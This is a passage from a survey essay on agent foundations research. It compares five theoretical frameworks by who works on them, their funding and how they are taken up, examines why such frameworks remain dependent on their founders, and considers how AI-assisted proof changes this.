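The same gap affects any attempt to apply theorems about AIXI to real systems. AIXI Labs expects agents that keep learning and plan far ahead to converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, but acknowledges that this claim needs to be made more rigorous. One reader accepted that a theorist could define a sequence of agents that converges in this way, but saw little reason to expect the systems people train to do so. AIXI maximises reward, whereas developers use reward to signal what they want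 and prefer training methods in which that signal works, such as short episodes with a well-protected reward.

A member of AIXI Labs told another reader that large language models are the best known approximation to AIXI. This may be a helpful way to think about them, but no theorem about AIXI applies to a given model until someone specifies in what respect the model differs from AIXI and bounds the difference.

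### Agents made of agents

Richard Ngo's proposal, coalitional agency, treats agents as made up of smaller agents that cooperate and compete. The central idea, Ngo writes in *Coalitional agency*, is that the dynamics inside one type of agent often recur in other types, and at many scales. The same principles might then apply to a person's conflicting desires, a company and a country.

Ngo wants to combine expected utility theory with **active inference**, a theory from neuroscience. In active inference, an agent constantly predicts what it will observe, and a goal is a prediction so firm that the agent acts to make it come true. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) presents the theory as including the principles of both expected utility and Bayesian experimental design, the study of how to choose informative observations.

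The framework includes expected utility maximisation as a special case. Suppose an agent's goal assigns a probability of 90% to a warm room and 10% to a cold one. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, −0.11 and −2.30, serve as utilities, and if we ignore the value of information, the agent maximises expected utility. When the value of information is included, the agent explores without a separate exploration bonus.

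According to Ngo, active inference lacks an account of strategic conflict between an agent's own goals. Expected utility theory handles conflict, but is a poor guide to merging agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, with utilities proportional to the amount. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to how the cake is divided. Ngo proposes that they instead agree on a procedure that gives neither a reason to cheat, such as one person cutting the cake and the other choosing. Within a single active inference agent, prediction markets would settle beliefs, auctions actions, and votes values. Ngo hypothesises that ideal bargainers would often converge on something like this procedure.

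One critic answered that Alice and Bob should agree to give all the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, since each would get more on average. Ngo replied that this gives both of them a reason to misreport the costs, and whoever gets no cake a reason to back out. That is a fair point about real bargaining, but nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely enough to prove it.

Wyeth objects that a basic chess engine is a useful agent without any subagents, and that if every cooperating part counts, a material made of molecules might count as a coalition too. This is the same problem as the trivial utility function. Describing something as a coalition is informative only if conflicts between the parts affect what the whole does. *Why Subagents?* gives an example of such a conflict, in which an agent keeps whichever pizza it already has, pepperoni or mushroom. No utility function over toppings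 describes this agent, but it can be described as two subagents that can each veto a trade.

Ngo accepts that the smallest subagents, such as one that picks up a cup, might be simple utility maximisers, and expects coalitional agents and agents like AIXI to become alike in the limit of perfect planning. Ngo and Wyeth therefore disagree about the agents between these extremes, which include every agent that exists.

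### The case for several partial theories

Kosoy's examples support keeping more than one theory. She notes that infra-Bayesianism, quantilization and Nash bargaining came from work on concrete problems, not from arguments about the VNM axioms. Appel could unify them only because they already existed. Kosoy also expects that if the LTA's separate directions succeed, merging them will take further work.

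Two theories of the same object can also lead researchers to look for different results, even when either researcher could have found both. Appel thinks of an infrafunction as a guarantee against the worst case, and proved that agents with such goals have no reason to change them. The commenter who wanted to merge infrafunctions sees them as a capacity for compromise, and noticed that merged agents can merge again.

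A partial theory is often easier to use. An engineer can use a CID to identify a possible incentive without deciding whether AIXI can be repaired or which prior a learner should have. Economists and psychologists also use separate mathematical models for different parts of their subjects, without waiting for a theory of the whole.

Partial theories can contradict each other about the same agent. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that a committee should sign contracts until it has a single utility function, while Garrabrant thinks a couple may reasonably prefer a coin toss to either of its outcomes. The conflict can be stated exactly in Appel's framework, where a merged agent's score for a lottery must equal the average score of the lottery's outcomes on the first view but may be higher on the second.

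## Who works on each framework

Few people work full time on any of the five frameworks. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety. It lists ten FTEs for MIRI's agent foundations work, which it marks as closed in 2024. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey whose compilers spent about two hours on each topic, lists three FTEs for the LTA, or about half a percent of the 620. This percentage is rough because Arb Research assigns more than 500 FTEs to training existing models to behave better, which suggests that the two sources define the field differently.

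Arb Research's survey lists eight people under agent foundations but gives no headcount. Five of them have worked with Altair's group, Dovetail. The survey's theory section has no separate entry for selection theorems or geometric rationality.

The table gives the best evidence that others have taken up each framework. It uses the grades defined at the start: commentary, work by people whom the originators or their successors trained or paid, and independent work.

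| Framework | Main group in 2026 | Strongest uptake | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection theorems | None | Nayebi's theorems on world models and memory | Independent |
| Agent structure problem | Dovetail: two leaders and about four to six fellows | Cross's theorem on robust policies | Trained or paid |
| LTA | CORAL: two or three researchers | Software by Aryal and colleagues | Independent, but an experiment |
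| Geometric rationality | None | Proofs by StrivingForLegibility and Appel | Independent |
| CIDs | Causal Incentives Working Group | Extensions of the group's world-model theorems | Independent |

### Selection theorems

Wentworth's 2021 post on selection theorems at first drew mostly commentary. Rohin Shah drafted a summary for an alignment newsletter, and another reader published an analysis of how arguments from selection theorems work. A couple of years later, a reviewer who thought the post valuable added that they hadn't seen much research on selection theorems since. Wentworth also seems to have turned to other topics. Arb Research lists his recent work under natural abstractions, which concerns the concepts that different minds would share, and under proposals for AI systems that accept shutdown.

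Nayebi's paper is the clearest later case of independent work. Nayebi, who works in machine learning, neuroscience and robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, credits Wentworth with articulating the "selection-style" argument that the paper pursues, but takes the technical material from elsewhere. Nayebi extends the theorems of Richens and colleagues, using a standard statistical method for breaking down regret. For hidden states, the paper uses predictive-state representations, a reinforcement learning method that describes a state by the predictions one can make from it.

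Nayebi therefore took only a question and a name from Wentworth. The theorems Nayebi extends came from Google DeepMind researchers who had been studying causal incentives. This is a fair way to use a framework that Wentworth proposed as a method, but it makes the work weaker evidence that the framework was needed.

People in the other groups have also used the name "selection theorem". Harwood used it for his result on lookup tables, and the projects Kosoy offered newcomers in 2025 included "selection theorems from Algorithmic Information Theory". Neither case shows that anyone needed one of Wentworth's results.

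Other researchers reach similar results from different starting points. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers a population of copies of an AI agent, such as the deployed instances of one model family. In each situation, a copy either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task, and the people who use it reward one or the other. The paper derives which behaviour selection favours and how much a copy loses by departing from it. This is close to what Wentworth asked for, but the model comes from Brennan and Lo's 2011 work on evolution.

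### The agent structure problem

Garrabrant and Wentworth posed the agent structure problem, but most of the organised work on it has come from Altair. After the AI Safety Camp project that led to his formalism, Altair advertised a paid fellowship in September 2024. According to his *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), he accepted three of the 14 applicants, and a member of the Safety Camp team joined as a fourth fellow.

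The money came from a $60,000 grant by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from advanced AI. By mid-February 2025, Altair had paid the fellows about $24,000 for about 1,000 hours of research at $25 an hour, or roughly six months of full-time work for one person. The fellows wrote four explanations of existing results, two posts with small results of their own and two opinion pieces, but no papers. Altair wrote that in three years he had not produced a result.

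Dovetail then won a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds speculative research. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Harwood's project at Dovetail among 15 "opportunity seeds" worth up to £500,000 each. Dovetail's grant may be much smaller, since ARIA wrote in its *Mathematics for Safe AI funding call* that most projects would probably cost less than the maximum.

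With this money, Dovetail (2025) advertised ten-week fellowships at a rate of £36,000 a year and planned to extend some of them to a full year. One suggested project was to find a more plausible set of goals for the theorem that general agents contain world models. At least seven fellows took part the following winter. Several gave talks on their projects in early 2026, including Cifuentes on agents that choose at random and Cross on the structure of robust policies.

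For its next round, Dovetail (2026) raised the rate to £62,400 a year, or £12,000 for a full-time fellow over ten weeks. Applicants had to live in the UK, and the grant required fellows to finish by mid-August. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) forwarded the advertisement to its members, noting that applicants needed strong mathematics but no experience of AI safety.

Dovetail had no papers in early 2025, but its members have since produced Cross's theorem, Cifuentes's paper and the paper by Harwood, Faustino and Altair. Nayebi cites the last two only in passing, and Dovetail paid or trained most of the people involved, so the work belongs in the middle grade.

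Much of this work is also about world models, which are only one part of the agent structure problem. Cifuentes builds on Richens and colleagues and doesn't use Altair's formalism. Cross takes part of the setting from Altair and is so far the main example of someone other than Altair proving a theorem with it.

ARIA gave another of its seeds to three researchers from outside this circle, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Nathaniel Virgo, who work at two research companies and the University of Hertfordshire. Their project combines what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "physical" and "intentional" stances. The physical stance predicts a system from its physical make-up, and the intentional stance predicts it by treating it as having beliefs and goals. The question of how these two descriptions fit together is close to Altair's, although the project has a different name and history.

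### The learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy is involved in most work on the LTA. She leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), directs AI research at the nonprofit ALTER, and is a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa, where her thesis research is also on the LTA. In her funding proposal, Kosoy names two people on CORAL's team, herself and Alexander Appel, and says spending over the previous year was about $400,000. The money came from ARIA, the LTFF, MIRI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery, though MIRI and the LTFF paid Kosoy directly.

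The proposal was to hire a third researcher for about a year, but it raised no money. CORAL may have grown anyway, because Vinayak Pathak gives it as his affiliation in his October 2026 paper with Kosoy. So Arb Research's figure of three FTEs for 2025 is still about right. Arb names Kosoy, Appel and Gergely Szücs.

ARIA supports the LTA through an opportunity seed for CORAL and, separately, a project at ALTER. The ALTER project is one of 22 theory projects in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's £59 million programme to develop mathematical guarantees for AI systems. Most of the other theory projects come from university computer scientists and mathematicians, so the LTA now shares a funder with researchers outside the alignment community, though this doesn't mean they have adopted it.

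Kosoy has tried repeatedly to bring in more people. In 2022 she advertised for someone to help explain infra-Bayesianism and for a mathematician to work on the agenda, and that September she announced a prize and a "fast track" to alignment research at ALTER. She has also mentored at least two cohorts in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. In *Agent Foundations track in MATS* (2023), she links to three pieces of work from the first cohort and says the most impressive was still unpublished. One scholar from that cohort had taken a long-term position on the agenda. She recorded a series of *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* for later scholars.

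In February 2025 Kosoy proposed her own mentorship programme, with stipends for two to four people over three months. She reported modest interest, then cancelled the programme for lack of funding. She sent applicants to PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other fields, and signed up as a mentor there again for summer 2026. Pathak had publicly asked to see the list of projects before deciding whether to apply to Kosoy's programme, and twenty months later he was her co-author.

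These programmes have produced more exposition than new theory, partly because Kosoy's typical project is to write exposition. Few people work on the LTA. Arb Research's list of LTA work for 2025 includes a paper by Kosoy, another by Appel and Kosoy, Gelb's introduction to infra-Bayesianism and an article on physicalism by Marcus Ogren, Kosoy's spouse.

The main exception is a paper by Aryal and colleagues on the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. Neither Kosoy nor Appel is among its 15 authors. Fourteen of them, based in places as far apart as Buenos Aires, Zurich and Fresno, share first authorship. The fifteenth, Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago, mentored them through SPAR, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors. A workshop at a 2026 conference on reinforcement learning accepted the paper. Aryal and colleagues use the theory's definitions and update rule,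 so this counts as real uptake. They note that existing work on infra-Bayesianism is mostly theoretical. Their paper tests the theory in small examples and adds no theorems.

Learning theorists outside the agenda have arrived at some of the same ideas. Kosoy and Pathak cite a framework by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David in which each hypothesis offers a set of acceptable labels, as in Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning*. Research on robust Markov decision processes goes back at least to 2005. Kosoy's terminology has moved closer to this literature's, and she now uses "robust bandits" for what she first called "imprecise bandits". Anyone measuring the agenda's influence by searching for "infra-Bayesianism" would therefore miss some of its recent results and how much of the subject other people were already studying.

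### Geometric rationality

Garrabrant published the eight posts of the series within a month, seven of them on consecutive days in November 2022. The most popular post received 192 points from LessWrong's readers, compared with 144 for Kosoy's main statement of the LTA, so the ideas got plenty of attention. Garrabrant posted a question about concave utility functions in April 2023 and then nothing more on the forum for at least two years. Arb Research lists a newer paper by Garrabrant and others on factored space models, but it is about causality at different levels of detail.

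Nobody else has made geometric rationality a main line of research, as Altair did with agent structure. The later expositions, such as *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* and Harwood's posts, were occasional pieces, and Harwood's work at Dovetail is mostly about world models and agent structure.

Two people, StrivingForLegibility and Appel, proved new results that count as independent work on Garrabrant's subject. StrivingForLegibility tied Garrabrant's framework to the VNM axioms, and Appel incorporated its bargaining formula into infra-Bayesianism. Both results make the framework look less distinctive.

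The mathematics behind geometric rationality is used much more widely than the name. Gamblers and investors use the Kelly criterion, and economists use Nash bargaining. In *Alignment by Socialization*, selection favours whatever maximises a population's long-run growth, which depends on a geometric average when good and bad luck affect all the copies together. None of this counts as adoption of geometric rationality, because these results either came before Garrabrant's series or rest on older work.

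### Causal influence diagrams

CIDs have the strongest institutional base of the five. Arb Research lists the Causal Incentives Working Group among Google DeepMind's safety teams and names Tom Everitt, Zac Kenton and Jonathan Richens among the company's safety researchers. Papers from the group and its collaborators also have authors at the University of Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of Toronto. There is no published headcount, and people who contribute to a paper or two may work mostly on other things.

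Unlike the other frameworks, this one was developed mainly in academic papers. *Agent Incentives* appeared in 2021 at AAAI, a large general AI conference. In 2024, *The Reasons that Agents Act* appeared at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, while *Robust agents learn causal world models* appeared at ICLR and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* at NeurIPS, two of the main machine-learning conferences. *General agents contain world models* appeared in 2025 at ICML, another main machine-learning conference. Reviewers from outside the alignment community have therefore checked this work, which rarely happens with LessWrong posts, though acceptance doesn't show that other researchers are using it.

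Francis Rhys Ward, who worked on intention and deception, now has his own research group. ARIA funds it to study how to get an AI system to report what it knows, the problem addressed by the impossibility theorem he published with Friedl and colleagues. Ward is one of the framework's original researchers, so his group is evidence that the work is continuing but doesn't show that it has spread to other people.

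Outsiders use both the causal influence diagrams (CIDs) and the theorems, but they have built more on the theorems. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, researchers from a Korean university had a language model draw a CID of its own task. Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism of goal-directedness is a serious response, but it comments on the work rather than extending it. Nayebi, Cifuentes, and Lu and colleagues have proved new results that build on the world-model theorems of Richens and his co-authors.

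Most of those later results don't need a CID. The theorem they extend is about Markov decision processes, and readers can follow its proof without knowing what a utility node is. The group's research has therefore had more influence than its notation, whereas Wentworth's term "selection theorems" has spread further than any of his results.

### Shared people and a shared funder

Some researchers have contributed to more than one of the five frameworks. Appel works on infra-Bayesianism and proved the theorem that connects it to Nash bargaining. Harwood writes about geometric averages and helps to run Dovetail. Garrabrant asked the original question about agent structure three years before publishing on geometric rationality. When one of these people uses another's framework, it shows that specialists find the framework useful, but it doesn't increase the number of researchers in the field.

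Much of the funding also comes from one agency, ARIA. Three of the 15 seeds in its programme went to Dovetail, CORAL and Ward, so it supports work on the agent structure problem, the LTA and CIDs. ARIA's priorities can change quickly. It had planned to give a nonprofit £18 million to develop machine learning for the Safeguarded AI programme, but has since cancelled that part of the programme in what it calls a strategic pivot.

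## Why frameworks stay with their founders

A framework shows **founder dependence** if progress on it stops or loses direction when one person stops working on it. This is different from having few researchers. A group of three might cope with losing any one member if they all know where the work is going, and a large group might still lose direction without its leader.

The founders of two of the five frameworks have already turned to other work. After Garrabrant stopped writing about geometric rationality, other people proved some results about it, but nobody took the lead. Garrabrant has since joined a new agent foundations team, and the example projects that Gillen lists for it concern concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. After Wentworth moved on from selection theorems, other people kept proving them, but nobody seems to have taken over his plan to merge them into a few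 fundamental ones.

By contrast, Garrabrant and Wentworth posed the agent structure problem, and Altair then built a group around it. Kosoy still leads the LTA, and the main CID researchers are still active, so nobody has seen how either framework would do without them.

### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

In 2023 Nate Soares, who had co-written MIRI's early case for a theory of agents, argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. He had noticed that skilled newcomers with their own ideas start new lines of research instead of speeding up existing ones. Several attempts to get such people to work in one direction had failed. He thought helpers could perhaps double a leader's speed, and gave Appel's work with Kosoy as an example.

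If Soares is right, we should expect frameworks to stay with their founders, since the people best able to take over a framework would rather build their own. Wyeth and Ngo fit this description, but Altair, who adopted other people's question, doesn't.

Soares considered this a healthy way for a field to grow, but worried about the time it takes. If every line of research takes exactly 30 years to succeed, ten people who each start their own will still wait 30 years for the first success. One reader objected that research times are unpredictable. If they follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 years, the first of ten lines succeeds after three years on average, which is as fast as ten people who combine their efforts perfectly on one line. But an exponential distribution also allows for success in the first week. If each line instead needs ten years of groundwork, then an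 exponential wait averaging 20 years, the first success takes 12 years on average. Working separately therefore loses more time when each line needs a lot of groundwork.

Kosoy replied in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the LTA is an exception because it has "shovel-ready problems" that people can work on in parallel. She planned to put considerable effort into recruiting. More than three years later, CORAL still has only two or three researchers. This doesn't refute her claim that more people would help, since she never had the money to hire many.

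Later results suggest that work on the learning-theoretic agenda does accumulate. Kosoy posted about a bandit learner in May 2024, then built on it with Appel and later with Pathak. Because she is an author of all this work, it doesn't show that anyone would continue it without her.

The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues is better evidence against Soares's claim. Nayebi, Cifuentes, and Lu and colleagues extended it from outside the original group, mostly by changing one or two assumptions. Soares's claim set aside incremental work, and he might say these extensions are incremental, but a framework needs that kind of work from outsiders when its founder leaves.

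### Long preparation and unwritten knowledge

Frameworks may stay with their founders because newcomers need long preparation, much of which only the founder can give. Wentworth and Altair disagree about how much preparation is needed. Wentworth wrote that selection theorems need relatively little, and that nobody has to read the whole alignment literature before contributing. Altair reports that his team at AI Safety Camp spent most of its three months catching up on AI safety and agent foundations. His first paid fellows did essentially the same, although they were more committed to the subject. He extended their fellowship by four months because he thought the same people would now have a much better chance of getting results.

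Wentworth and Altair may have had different people in mind. Nayebi took little more than a question from Wentworth, because he already knew the mathematics from reinforcement learning. Altair turned away some applicants who knew too little mathematics and others who were too advanced for him to help. In any case, three months is too short to explain why a framework has no successors after several years. Dovetail's later fellowships lasted only ten weeks, with extensions for some fellows, and Cross and Cifuentes proved theorems during theirs.

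The second premise, that much of the knowledge is unwritten, has better support. Kosoy admitted in 2023 that most writing on the LTA covered the technical side and left people confused about its purpose, so she had to explain the motivation repeatedly in private. Resolution, a large nonprofit launched in 2026 to combine alignment theory with automated research, argues more generally that researchers learn which theorems are worth proving through long experience and intensive mentorship, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

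Mentors can only teach a few people at a time. Altair let each of his four fellows choose a different project, and he couldn't keep up with the technical details of all four. He later thought some fellows would have been just as happy to share a project, which would have let them learn from each other as well as from him.

This explanation does not easily account for geometric rationality. Garrabrant explained it in eight posts, and a reader who knows logarithms can follow most of them, but no one else has continued the work.

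### Unfamiliar notation

Infra-Bayesianism is the obvious example of a notation barrier, because readers have to learn about a-measures and infradistributions before they can follow most of the early proofs. But notation explains the lack of outside contributors only if outsiders would join once they could read the mathematics.

Work in the LTA has started to test this assumption. Kosoy and Pathak describe their problem in the ordinary language of bandit theory, and credal sets are the only unusual objects a reader needs. This also let them prove in a few lines that no learner can beat √*T*, because their problem includes the standard stochastic linear bandit, for which other researchers had proved the same limit in 2008. Kosoy is also writing her doctorate in the group of Shay Moran, who co-authored what she and Pathak call the most notable earlier work on hypotheses that describe only part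 of an environment. Learning theorists can now learn about the subject from papers in their own field.

Familiar mathematics makes it easier for people to start working on a framework, but they still need a reason to. CIDs had this advantage from the beginning, since decision analysts already used influence diagrams. Geometric rationality had it too, because its main tools are averages, logarithms and Nash bargaining.

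### Problems that only the founder can pose

A framework also depends on its founder if nobody else can tell what to prove next. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum discussion about how AI is upsetting academic mathematics, participants asked which alignment problems they could offer to mathematicians. One reader answered that many are ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician who sometimes thinks about them agreed.

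The reader's example of an ill-defined problem was how to reason about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, for instance if 7 weren't prime. No such situation exists, so someone must first decide, on philosophical grounds, what a good answer would look like. The problems that are too hard often involve proofs about arbitrary computer programs, which vary so much that little is true of all of them. Another participant, who had left the field a couple of years earlier, doubted that anyone can direct newcomers to the parts that matter, but one reply recommended Kosoy's agenda to mathematicians looking for a problem.

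This explanation fits the five frameworks better than preparation or notation does. Richens and colleagues stated a theorem with exact assumptions, such as that the agent chooses deterministically and sees the whole state. The obvious next question for outsiders was what happens without each assumption. Altair's hoped-for theorem gives outsiders fewer such questions as long as struct, its measure of agent structure, is undefined. Geometric rationality has the same difficulty, because finding the right boundary between its two averages is not yet a mathematical problem.

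The LTA has problems of both kinds. Kosoy and Pathak end their paper with questions that a learning theorist could start on right away, such as which other hypothesis classes have efficient learners. The search for a frugal universal prior is much more open-ended, and Kosoy's own judgement probably matters more there.

### Money and posts

A lack of funding partly explains why frameworks stay with their founders. Altair was impressed by his applicants and wished he could fund more of them, and Kosoy cancelled her mentorship programme because she couldn't pay for it.

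Skilled researchers are scarce as well as money. When Kosoy asked for funds to hire a third researcher at CORAL, the first two of the most likely causes of failure she listed were not finding a suitable person and hiring someone who turned out not to be skilled enough. In 2026 Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. Resolution's founders had already warned that a shortage of experienced researchers was one reason it was hard to spend money on alignment.

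The two shortages worsen each other, because newcomers need pay and training to become experienced researchers. Resolution said at its launch that it had no plans to recruit people who need substantial mentorship, and worried that it might reduce opportunities for them. Gillen's team within Resolution, however, hopes to take on interns and junior researchers later.

Garrabrant's post in a well-funded organisation hasn't revived geometric rationality, so a salary for the founder doesn't keep a framework alive either.

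### Publication, usefulness and the chance of being wrong

Four of the five frameworks began on internet forums. One reader of Soares's argument blamed forum culture, where reinventing an idea is more fun and more popular than building on someone else's. But academic reviewers reject work that ignores earlier results. Altair agrees that the forum-based safety community publishes too little in academic venues, and calls this mostly a mistake. However, he also says his first fellows wrote no papers because they had no results yet, so slow progress can lead to a lack of papers as well as result from it.

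Forum posts can also get little discussion. Kosoy's announcement of an infra-Bayesian paper in April 2025 received four comments, and her video lectures received none. Appel and Kosoy published a paper at the Conference on Learning Theory that year, but it is too early to say whether it will bring in more people. Pathak had already shown interest in the LTA in February 2025.

People may also stay away because these frameworks have no visible use for current AI systems. Resolution observes that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train the most advanced systems. Kosoy told Petillo in 2023 that her research had little contact with experiments, and that she hadn't yet got around to setting up an experimental group. Gillen expects the new team's work to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon, and thinks curiosity is an important motive for doing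 it. These are good reasons for a practical researcher to choose another topic, but the most widely extended result in these programs, the theorem of Richens and colleagues, has no obvious engineering use either. It may have attracted other researchers because it answers a question that people in machine learning were already debating, whether capable agents need world models.

Finally, people may stay away because a framework is wrong or leads nowhere. Geometric rationality is the best candidate. StrivingForLegibility's proof tied it to the VNM axioms, and a reader who accepts that proof may reasonably see little left to do. The reviewer who found little later research on selection theorems suggested that they might currently be too hard for the field. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that the LTA had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole program. The theorems proved since then partly support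 her, but very few people have looked for such an obstacle, and a framework's low uptake is not evidence that it fails if nobody has tried it.

### What five cases can show

The frameworks differ in several ways at once:

| Framework | Originator's role now | Mathematics | First outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection theorems | Moved on | Mostly familiar | Forum |
| Agent structure problem | Moved on; Altair leads | Familiar, but key terms undefined | Forum |
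| LTA | Still leads | Partly new | Forum |
| Geometric rationality | Moved on | Familiar | Forum |
| CIDs | Several people, still active | Adapted from decision analysis | Academic papers |

Causal influence diagrams (CIDs) have done best. They began with several researchers, an established notation and academic papers, and many of those researchers had jobs at Google DeepMind or good universities. Nobody can tell from this comparison which of these advantages mattered, because CIDs had all of them. Good researchers with secure jobs might also have succeeded with a new notation.

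The cases are more useful for ruling out explanations. Geometric rationality shows that easy mathematics and a clear explanation are not enough for a framework to spread, and the agent structure problem shows that someone new can take the lead on a question even if its key terms are undefined. Comparisons within one program also help, because the people and funding stay roughly the same. Outsiders built more on a precisely stated theorem from the causal incentives group than on the group's diagrams. This supports the view that well-posed problems matter, though it is only one example.

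The choice of cases is also biased. All five frameworks became well known enough for people to discuss them years later. The comparison leaves out any that disappeared as soon as their founders lost interest, so founder dependence may be more common than these five suggest.

### Does AI make up for the shortage of people?

Kosoy told Petillo that the main bottleneck was a shortage of theorists. AI systems can now do part of a theorist's job extremely well. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that 10,000 autonomous agents at OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. If these frameworks lacked only proofs, a founder with access to such systems would hardly need colleagues.

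Kosoy and Pathak's paper documents the use of AI-assisted proof in one of these programs, with an unusually clear account of who did what. They spent a few months on the problem and held many brainstorming sessions with GPT-5.6 and later GPT-6. They proved the hardness results and the first regret bound mostly by themselves, while the models helped find relevant literature. They then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound.

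The original algorithm repeats each action for a fixed number of rounds (10,000 if there are a million in total), while the improved one can stop early and so spends fewer rounds on bad actions. This advances the theory, but Kosoy and others had already defined robust bandits and their version of regret, and the first bound gave the model a specific result to improve.

In the forum discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a colleague of the alignment researcher David Lorell gave a less favourable report. Lorell tried to hand work to language models about once a day. The models were good at finding known facts and writing code, and occasionally completed a technically dense proof by combining known facts. For anything new, they were almost always useless, producing text that sounded relevant but made no sense. Asked later about the newer models Fable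 and Sol, the colleague said AI had dramatically sped up their coding even before Fable, but was otherwise still mostly a better search engine. Another participant, who was still testing the two models, had found them better at things earlier models already did fairly well. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so this report may already be out of date.

The difference between the two experiences is probably largely due to the kind of task. Resolution points out that AI's recent successes with the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems came from running systems on many well-defined questions. It expects alignment research to need more back-and-forth between people and machines, and warns that mistakes in judging which questions matter are very hard to catch. Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to try to speed up its work with AI, but Gillen doesn't know how much AI will help.

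AI systems can also propose problems. A participant in the discussion about mathematicians had just released *Math for AI Safety*, a public collection for which Claude and GPT had written more than a hundred pages of open problems in eight research agendas. Someone still has to decide which problems are worth solving, but the collection could give mathematicians a place to start that doesn't depend on a founder's time.

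AI systems should make other routine work cheaper. Altair once tried to hire contractors to write machine-checkable proofs of the good regulator theorem and a related result. Many people were interested, but they wanted more money than the proofs were worth to him. AI systems could now do much of this work, and could explain unfamiliar notation to newcomers as often as necessary.

AI therefore reduces the shortage of people who can prove things more than the shortage of people who can choose what to prove. This could make frameworks more dependent on their founders, since a founder with capable AI assistants has less reason to train a successor. But Kosoy and Pathak had to write down their observations, partial proofs and detailed guidelines before the models could help them, and a human successor could use those notes too.
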